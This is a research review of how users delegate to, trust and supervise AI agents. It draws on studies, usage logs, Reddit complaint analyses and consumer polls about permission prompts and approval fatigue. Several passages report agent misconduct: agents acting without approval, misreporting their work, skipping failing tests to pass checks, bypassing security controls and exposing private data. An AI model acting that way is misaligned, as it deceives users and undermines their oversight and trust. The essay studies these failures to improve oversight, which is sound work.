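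| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The same students were happy to let the agent search files and compare offers but wanted it to stop before it sent an email. The researchers had presented the submission check as the highest-stakes task, since handing in the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, but its ratings were close to those for planning a schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and that trust probably depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to other people.

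The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second. In the submission check, the agent only named a file, which the student could open, and didn't submit anything. The comparison is therefore between sending something and giving advice, and it would be odd to want an agent to ask permission before giving advice you requested. Perhaps the students wanted a say before the agent did anything at all.

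The schedule task provides a little evidence against that simpler explanation. The agent saved a file in the student's folder without announcing it. Eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them, but the average wish to be asked was only 2.55. A student can delete an unwanted file but can't unsend an email, so reversibility probably matters. But the email also went to a professor, whose opinion students care about, whereas the file wasn't sent to anyone.

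The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result. It always came second, after a harmless file search, so it was the first time students saw the agent affect another person. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes and call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently. For example, researchers could have the agent send the same email to a professor or to the student's own address, either immediately or after a delay in which the student could cancel it.

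### Regret, error and surprise

Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" for what a user feels when her agent has competently done something she would not have authorised. They distinguish it from two better-known reactions. One is distrust after an error, as when the email gives the professor the wrong date. The other is automation surprise, which Sarter and Woods described in pilots whose cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. A user would experience this if she found a sensible email in her sent folder and couldn't work out why the agent had sent it.

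A user with delegation regret knows what the agent did, understands why and thinks the email is good, but objects that the agent sent it without her approval. Marta's complaint about the message to the conference organiser is similar. The distinction is useful because each reaction calls for a different remedy. More accurate agents would reduce errors and better explanations would reduce surprise, but neither would satisfy Marta.

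It is less clear that the students felt delegation regret. Their instructions were to have the agent write the email *and send it*. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought there should have been "a guardrail" so that a person could review it first. A human assistant with the same instructions would have had actual authority to send the email, and few people would accuse him of overstepping.

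The students' objection still makes sense because, as the same student pointed out, someone may want to add or remove something once she sees the draft. But this is an expectation about how an agent should carry out a task she authorised, which is different from objecting that the agent did something nobody requested.

The researchers' question may also have made the reaction look more uniform than it was. All 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking, but the researchers had asked them what was most confusing or risky about the task. The researchers had no direct rating of regret and inferred it when students rated the result as successful but also expressed discomfort.

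The unannounced schedule file is closer to an unrequested action. However, one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file, which fits automation surprise at least as well as regret. A better test would have an agent do something useful that nobody requested and report it clearly. Researchers could then ask users whether they would rather the agent had not acted.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that real accounts and real professors would produce stronger reactions than a test account did. This is plausible, but people who say on a questionnaire that an agent should ask first may want this less when they have to spend time answering its questions every day.

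### Deals that seemed fair

Users can judge an email their agent wrote by reading it, but a price it negotiated is much harder to judge because they don't see what a better negotiator would have achieved. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers the best evidence so far on this problem.

In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods that included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

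Anthropic also ran three copies of the market at the same time, but the deals in them didn't count. In the real market and one copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two copies, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know about this difference until they had completed a survey.

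Because the same items sold in several markets, Anthropic could estimate how much the choice of model affected the results. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. These differences are 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. Participants also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. In the most striking case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

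Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a 4 meant the deal was fair to both. The average was 4.05 for deals Opus made and 4.06 for deals Haiku made. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Someone with a weaker agent might still be satisfied. Suppose the owner of the bike would have accepted anything over $30. When it sells for $38, she is $8 better off than at her minimum and has no reason to complain. If Opus had sold it, she would have been $35 better off. She can't see the $27 she missed, so her satisfaction doesn't show how well the agent represented her. More experience wouldn't necessarily help, because every sale above her minimum would look like a success.

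However, participants did have some basis for comparison. Before the survey, Anthropic showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, though not which market was real or which model they had used. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The rankings are therefore compatible with participants noticing nothing and also with many of them noticing a modest difference.

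The fairness averages are also hard to interpret because the two ends of the scale represent unfairness to different sides, so ratings of 2 and 6 average to a perfectly fair 4. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, which is plausible, but these data don't establish it. Ordinary users, who would see only one market, would be even less likely to notice.

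The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price estimates may also be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid, so participants' instructions had little influence on the results.

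Some agents also made mistakes that don't show up in prices. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up small talk about moving into a new home. That was harmless among colleagues, but a stranger might have relied on a false statement made in the user's name.

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents represented their users without asking the users whether they were satisfied. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and agents traded the books after a short chat with each person. Participants also ranked ten books by interest, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what their users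 wanted.

### Confidence in work with a hidden flaw

Users can also be satisfied with poor work even when they have everything they need to judge it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour with a coding agent. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Their task, from a real hiring assessment, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

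The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions mentioned, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, agents tended to construct a circular one. For example, an agent might label everyone with few meetings and short hours as "likely to leave" and then train a model to predict that label from meetings and hours. The model would be over 90% accurate, but only because it had learned the agent's own rule.

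Fifteen participants submitted work that included a trained model. Eleven of these models had the circular flaw, and none of the 11 participants who submitted them noticed it, including four who reported relatively high expertise. The researchers chose a task on which they knew agents would make this mistake, so the result does not estimate how often AI-assisted work is flawed.

Participants who reported more trust in AI before the session were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid than that of other participants. This suggests that a user's confidence after a task may partly reflect how much they already trusted AI.

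How people used the agent was more informative. Those who stayed more involved understood their work better afterwards (0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete work but could answer none of the questions about how it had been done. One data scientist answered all of them but completed only an eighth of the task. People's descriptions of their own habits were not a reliable guide either, since seven of the 12 less expert participants were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved.

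The sample is small and comes from one company. Expertise and trust tended to go together, and only one participant had high expertise and low trust, so Ma and colleagues can conclude little about the effect of either alone. The time limit probably made it harder to both finish the work and understand it, since job applicants, who worked without AI, had been given several days.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

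In the study by He and colleagues, letting participants review plans helped them little. Those who could edit plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Approving each action also took more effort and lowered confidence in the execution, but it did less harm than plan review to tasks that were already going well.

The students' ratings suggest a more selective approach, in which users set different permissions for different types of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned. The other seven, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

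One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants who set rules had the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. The difference between the rules and AI reviewer groups was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

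The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and usually said yes when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked only excessive actions, but just 10 of 35 participants chose it. The others couldn't have known this in advance, so their choice was reasonable.

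It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. Part of the explanation is that those who chose "never" didn't get the question, so a more permissive group answered it. But even counting everyone, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Writing a rule may make people feel they have already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this.

Rules reduced the number of permission questions from 18 to about 11. Including setup time, though, participants who used rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 for those asked to approve every action, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving every action protected people best in a session of about 11 minutes, but over weeks of use, people might start approving actions without looking. All three groups felt similarly in control, so asking users how safe they felt would not have revealed which design protected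 them.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted anything outside the assigned tasks as excessive, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about the call approved it, and some may have been glad of the help. Participants also had no real money or privacy at stake, and people might refuse more often if they did.

### Remedies that remain proposals

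In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do, and 13 wanted stronger requests for confirmation. The researchers propose that an agent show the draft of an email before sending it, or the changes to a file before making them, but they haven't tested this. A preview might work better than a plan, because a draft shows exactly what the recipient will get, while a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. But previews would slow the agent down, and in a long task the agent often can't preview a later action until it has the results of earlier ones.

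They also propose a running log of every file the agent touches, which would have revealed the unannounced schedule. Users could check it without having to approve anything, but they will probably stop reading it if it records too much.

He and colleagues suggest having the agent first run the whole task in a simulation, so that the user can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. This fits their finding that people trusted the currency trades less after seeing the execution. However, the agent has to do the work twice, and many tasks, such as bargaining with a stranger, are hard to simulate.

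For permissions, Yan suggests that the program learn narrower rules from what users approve. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the program could offer to allow those and continue to ask about new recipients. For actions that users can undo, the program could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. Narrower rules would settle more decisions in advance, but users would have more rules to maintain. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people given too many options may fall back on settings that are too permissive or too strict.

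*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. An agent with general permission to send email would still need a reason, based on the user's request, to write to a conference organiser. But something has to judge what the request covers, and if the agent does this itself, it may repeat the misjudgement that caused the problem.

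None of these proposals would have helped the owner of the broken bike. She could have previewed the sale, approved it and read a complete log, and $38 would still have looked reasonable. To learn that she could have got more, she would have needed to see what similar bikes had sold for, or to have a different agent negotiate separately, which would have cost more and taken more of the buyers' time.

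## What usage records and users' complaints show

Companies that supply agents have usage records for far more people than an experiment could include, and these records cover months of work that matters to the users. Many users also describe their disappointments online, often at length.

### Turning off the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but through the API it can see only single actions, not how they fit together. For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

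Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people start by checking each step in advance, and later let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

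The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that users are watching closely than it seems. A user who gets a prompt before each action can refuse it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent, and she would probably do it more often even if she were paying less attention than before. Logs can't show whether users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. Some interruptions also aren't objections, since in 7% of cases the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

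According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In another 11%, it stopped to request approval before acting.

Anthropic's finding that the agent stops itself more often than users stop it may not hold outside its own data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. The comparison with Anthropic's data is imperfect because programmers who publish their logs are an unusual group, the sessions are mostly more recent,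 and the two studies may not count the same things as a question.

Interruptions are also a small part of how users object. In about 46% of turns, the programmers afterwards corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Not all of this is disappointment, since a correction may just be the next instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which developers rarely specified a task in full at the start and refined it as they went.

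### Earned trust, or different people

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", but the logs record only that users relied on the agent, not whether they did so out of trust or for other reasons.

The best support for Anthropic's interpretation comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If they trusted the agent more, they had good reason to. But they work for the company that makes Claude Code, and other users may be slower to notice such an improvement.

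Anthropic also points out that some users may always have wanted fewer prompts and simply took a while to find the setting.

A changing mix of users could produce the same rise even if no one's trust grew. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keen on automation from the start.

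Suppose cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and keen users 45%, and these rates never change. If 70% of new users are cautious, new users average 20.5%. If most cautious users then lose interest and make up only 10% of those who reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 41.5%. The inputs are invented, but both averages are close to the published ones. Anthropic could check whether this explains the published rise by plotting only the accounts that reached 750 sessions, including how often they auto-approved at the beginning.

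Some evidence suggests that people do differ this much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% could come from almost anything, including change over time.

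Anthropic also measured the longest turns, about one in a thousand, which grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, and Anthropic thinks the new users may be part of the reason.

### Are the tasks getting easier?

Newer data from OpenAI suggest that people are giving agents harder work, which counts against the possibility that they approve less because the work is easier. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users with personal accounts sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who sent at least one request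 estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These figures probably exaggerate the change. Someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one large one, even if her typical request stays the same. If one request in 50 is large, a user who sends 10 a month has an 18% chance of sending a large one, and a user who sends 50 has a 64% chance. Long tasks are also not necessarily risky. But tasks probably weren't getting much easier while these shares rose so quickly.

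Johnston and colleagues also show that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and that growth was fastest among people who weren't software developers. An average over all users in June therefore covers a rather different group of people than an average in January.

### Approving without reading

Users who leave permission prompts on may not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. They seem to take plans more seriously than single commands.

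The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. At OpenAI, a second agent reviews actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them. A person who reads every prompt might therefore also approve nearly all of them. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them one they should refuse.

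Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

That drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the drop could partly reflect that people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, even if people rejected three times as many of these commands when their own work was at risk, they would approve more than half.

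Many users change their settings to avoid permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Both companies also found users who let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues think that frustration with constant prompts drives people to such settings. Changing a setting is a deliberate choice rather than a lapse of attention, but it doesn't clearly show trust, since a user may doubt the agent and still find the prompts unbearable.

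Developers' own accounts fit this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The paper argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a program shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that agents learn permission rules from what users approve, because an agent could learn a rule from approvals users gave without thinking.

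People who carefully check an agent's output can still approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for lax review of actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

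Unread prompts contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that weak review by the user was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so reading it carefully might not have helped.

Fatigue probably explains much of the approving without reading and some of the decisions to turn prompts off. Its role will be harder to judge from newer records, because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A user who approves nothing may now just be using the default setting.

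### What people complain about

Users who complain at least describe what went wrong. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they identified 6,623 delegation failures in 4,367 of the posts. When two of the researchers checked a sample, nearly everything the model had flagged was correct, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

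They sorted the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Example from a post |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure: the agent wastes time or money, or stops too early | 29.0% | It apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence failure: it departs from instructions or from an agreed plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent quietly did something else |
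| Misrepresentation: it gives a false account of its work, tools or sources | 17.3% | It reported that it had updated 15 files but had missed one |
| Autonomy boundary failure: it misjudges what it may do | 15.7% | The user wanted only advice, but it began rewriting the text |
| Social norm violation: it flatters, gives in too easily or sounds too certain | 6.8% | It agreed enthusiastically with all feedback |
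| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization: it passes a check but defeats the purpose | 1.9% | Asked to make failing software tests pass, it marked them to be skipped |

The unrequested email to the conference organiser would count as an autonomy boundary failure. The most common failure of this type is taking on work outside the task (7.5% of all failures), followed by taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%).

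Complaints that an agent should have asked outnumbered complaints that it asked needlessly by 276 to 81, even though many users turn the prompts off. Someone can be tired of approving every command and still want to be asked before the agent runs one that deletes her files. People are also more likely to post about lost files than about an unnecessary click.

For the same reason, the shares don't show how often each kind of failure happens. False reports by agents about their own work make up 10.3% of the failures reported on Reddit. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their logs by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of complaints and the second is a share of sessions. Also, a user who believed a false report would have had nothing to post about.

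### Fewer ignored instructions, more wasted effort

Over the 18 months, adherence failures, which include ignored instructions, fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of complaints. The share of termination and resource failures, mostly agents that keep running without making progress or cost too much, grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month.

Some of that growth occurs only because the shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose that of 100 complaints, 31 are about adherence, 24 about wasted effort and 45 about other things. If adherence complaints fall to 18 and nothing else changes, 87 complaints remain. The share for wasted effort rises from 24% to 27.6%, although the count is still 24. But growth of 0.6 points a month adds up to about 10 points over the whole period, so this effect is unlikely to be the full explanation.

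Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them larger tasks, which can waste more time and money. The growth in long requests to Codex fits this explanation. If so, solving one problem exposed users to another, because people wouldn't give a long task to an agent that can't follow a simple instruction.

The trend could also come from changes in who was posting. People who run models on their own computers complained most about agents that get stuck, perhaps because small models on home equipment are less stable. If their share of the posts grew, complaints about wasted effort would grow too.

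### What experienced users remember

Mittal and colleagues then gave each of their 73 experienced users short scenarios about five of the 23 failures. The users said whether each failure had happened to them, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again.

Before reading the scenarios, participants were asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants reported experiencing failures in all 23 categories. How often people recalled a type of failure was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (the correlation was −0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it before reading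 the scenarios.

Mittal and colleagues see this as a limit of memory. It may also result from the question, since a person asked for one bad experience will probably choose a striking one, not a typical one. Either way, asking people what went wrong will mostly collect vivid stories. The number of Reddit posts about a failure was no better guide to how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the experience figures are rough, which tends to pull any correlation towards zero.

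Participants tended to think that more serious failures would be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Participants gave bypassing a security control an average seriousness rating of 4.24, compared with 1.93 for needless requests for permission. Users will see a needless request, but an agent that disables a security check may leave no sign of it in its final message.

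This result is worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch mistakes, but it reflects what people expect to notice rather than what they actually notice. Participants' experience may also explain part of the result. They rated failures they hadn't experienced as both more serious and harder to notice, and few had experienced the more serious ones. Only one of 14 had seen an agent expose information, and five of 17 had seen one bypass a security control. Some of the others may have experienced these failures without finding out, and would have answered that they hadn't.

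### Learning, getting used to it, or leaving

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on the five-point scale than people who thought it could happen but hadn't experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. One participant had thrown away all of an agent's changes and redone the work themselves, yet called the failure only slightly serious.

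Participants who had experienced a failure may have learned how to cope with it. They thought it was easier to notice than did those who only imagined it, and they more often proposed practical remedies such as clearer instructions or checking the work. Those who only imagined it more often wanted to restrict the agent's permissions. The participant who redid the work now reads every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary. If most people respond like this, their lower ratings are reasonable, because the same failure would now do them less harm.

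A survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people can know about the dangers of agents without becoming more careful, perhaps because they have got used to them. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. However, the developers who knew of an incident may not have suffered one themselves, and the survey can't show whether they learned of the problem before or after they started approving actions this way.

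Alternatively, the people who minded failures most may have left. Everyone in the study still delegated often, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad failure. This could account for the whole difference in seriousness ratings, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 20% of users would rate a certain failure 5 and the rest would rate it 2. Users who haven't experienced it would give it an average rating of 2.6. If everyone in the first group quits after experiencing it, the remaining users who have experienced it would rate it 2. The gap would be 0.6, the same as in the study.

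It is unclear which explanation matters most, and they may all be partly true. Learning has the most direct support, but that support comes from what participants said they do, and developers who say they review carefully don't always do so when a permission prompt appears. Suppliers could find out more from their own records by following every account whose agent had destroyed something and seeing whether the user checked more afterwards, carried on as before or stopped logging in. Studies that look only at completed sessions also leave out the ones people abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if users had abandoned another 20% of all sessions as total failures, the average success score in their data would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

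### Mostly programmers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development. Claude Code is a coding tool, and software made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic saw on its public API. Several of the Reddit communities are about coding tools. Mittal and colleagues looked for similar communities about writing or administrative work but found only small, mostly inactive ones.

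Programmers who rely on an agent have unusual advantages, because they can run the code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and often undo a bad change. Anthropic warns that people may hand over control more slowly in fields such as law or medicine, where it takes an expert to check the result. It also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For an agent that buys tickets and writes to people, the proportion could be much higher.

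Even programmers can misjudge how well they are protected. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 public cases in which people lost control of a coding agent. Most of these people were experienced developers, but they could not always tell a rule that the software enforced from an instruction that the model tended to follow. Similarly, a user who tells her travel-booking agent "never spend more than €400" can't tell from a year of obedience whether the software enforces that limit or the model has just followed her instruction so far.

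## What people say in surveys

Usage records mostly cover programmers, so researchers can learn little from them about people who have never let an agent buy or send anything. Researchers can survey those people about any task, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### What people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each participant rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

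People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Personal finance was in between at 2.07, but opinion on it was more divided than average, with 17.0% of answers in favor of handing over everything and 18.7% in favor of handing over nothing.

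Only one of the five travel tasks was booking, and the others included writing a packing list and finding a restaurant, so the high score for travel doesn't mean that people would let an agent book their flights. The communication tasks included drafting messages, which is different from sending them, so this result fits with the students wanting an agent to stop before it emailed a professor. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, too few to compare single tasks reliably.

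The participants also liked AI more than most people do. About 62% viewed it positively, and 54% used language models at least daily. By comparison, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 24% of Americans used chatbots daily.

### Why people delegate or hold back

Wheeler and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons to tick but don't report how often participants ticked each one. The evidence on reasons therefore comes from participants' other ratings and their written comments.

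Trust had the strongest link with delegation. People who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted it to do 0.47 points more of the task, after allowing for other factors. People also wanted the agent to do more if they had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. It is hard to tell what causes what, because someone who has just said she wants an agent to do a whole task will probably then say she trusts it.

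Concern about privacy was highest for mental health and finance, but it didn't predict how much people would delegate once the researchers held trust and the other factors constant. Privacy may still matter, because if worries about it make people trust an agent less, holding trust constant hides their effect.

When people described how they wanted the AI to work, they asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of answers and asked it to carry out the task in 48.0%, with some answers including both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep oversight or final authority. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say in only 8.8% of answers. They may have taken approval for granted, since the question didn't mention it,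 but these answers don't show that most of them want it.

People who want to hand over a task may still not value the service much. Respondents wanted to delegate more of the travel tasks than the workplace tasks, but they would pay a median of only $5 for a single travel task, compared with $15 for a workplace task.

### Three polls that seem to conflict

Companies with a commercial interest in agents paid for many of the 2026 consumer polls about them. Croud (2026), a marketing agency that helps brands appear in AI recommendations, surveyed 2,000 US consumers who matched the population in age and gender. It reported that 69% were open to AI buying for them without their approval in at least one category.

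Croud asked people about ten categories of purchase, and 69% were open to an agent buying without approval in at least one of them. The share for each category ranged from 21% for new insurance to 27% for subscriptions. The ten shares add up to 241%, so the average person accepted about 2.4 categories. The 69% includes anyone who would let an agent renew a magazine subscription and do nothing else. MediaPost (2026), a trade news site, left "in at least one category" out of its headline.

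A second poll seems to show people using agents while distrusting them. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention, with results weighted to match the population. In the survey, 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested.

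SEON's figure of 68% is almost certainly too high if "agent" means software that acts for its user. Only 49% of the adults in the Pew survey used chatbots at all in February 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want it in Charge* reports that 68% used AI for personal purposes in July 2026, however rarely. Nearly all of those people would have to use an agent every week for SEON's figure to be right. Bacudo's article doesn't define "agent", and many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots. If so, the two results hardly conflict, since a person can ask a chatbot for recipes every week without ever wanting to give it their payment card.

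The third claim, that 74% of people trust an agent more than their best friend, is based on a comparison that was only about shopping. In *Talk to my AI agent* (2026), Wright, Oteh and colleagues report that 74% would sooner trust an agent than their best friend to buy something for them. They work at Accenture, a consulting firm that advises retailers on AI, and surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries online in January 2026. The headline of Hale's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (2026) doesn't mention shopping.

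Someone who rates her best friend's ability to choose a printer at three out of ten and an agent's at four would be among the 74% who preferred the agent, but she may not want either of them to buy one. In the same survey, only 32% would let an agent choose a product for them to approve before payment, and 9% would let it buy on its own. So at least 65% of respondents preferred the agent to their friend but would not let it buy on its own.

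### How much of the conflict remains

The best evidence comes from the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) by Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. NORC at the University of Chicago ran the survey in autumn 2025 with 4,073 adults from a panel of randomly selected households. Respondents were told what an agent was before they were asked about one.

Two research firms asked related questions. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers, and Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes a survey of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada.

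| Survey | What the agent would do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Croud | Buy without approval in at least one of ten categories | 69% open to it |
| Croud | Buy household essentials without approval | 26% open to it |
| Consumer Reports | Buy routine products or services without approval each time | 64% uncomfortable, about 24% comfortable |
| Forrester | Complete a purchase and pay autonomously | About 75% uncomfortable |
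| Gartner | Make purchase decisions, in the most accepted categories | 11% willing |
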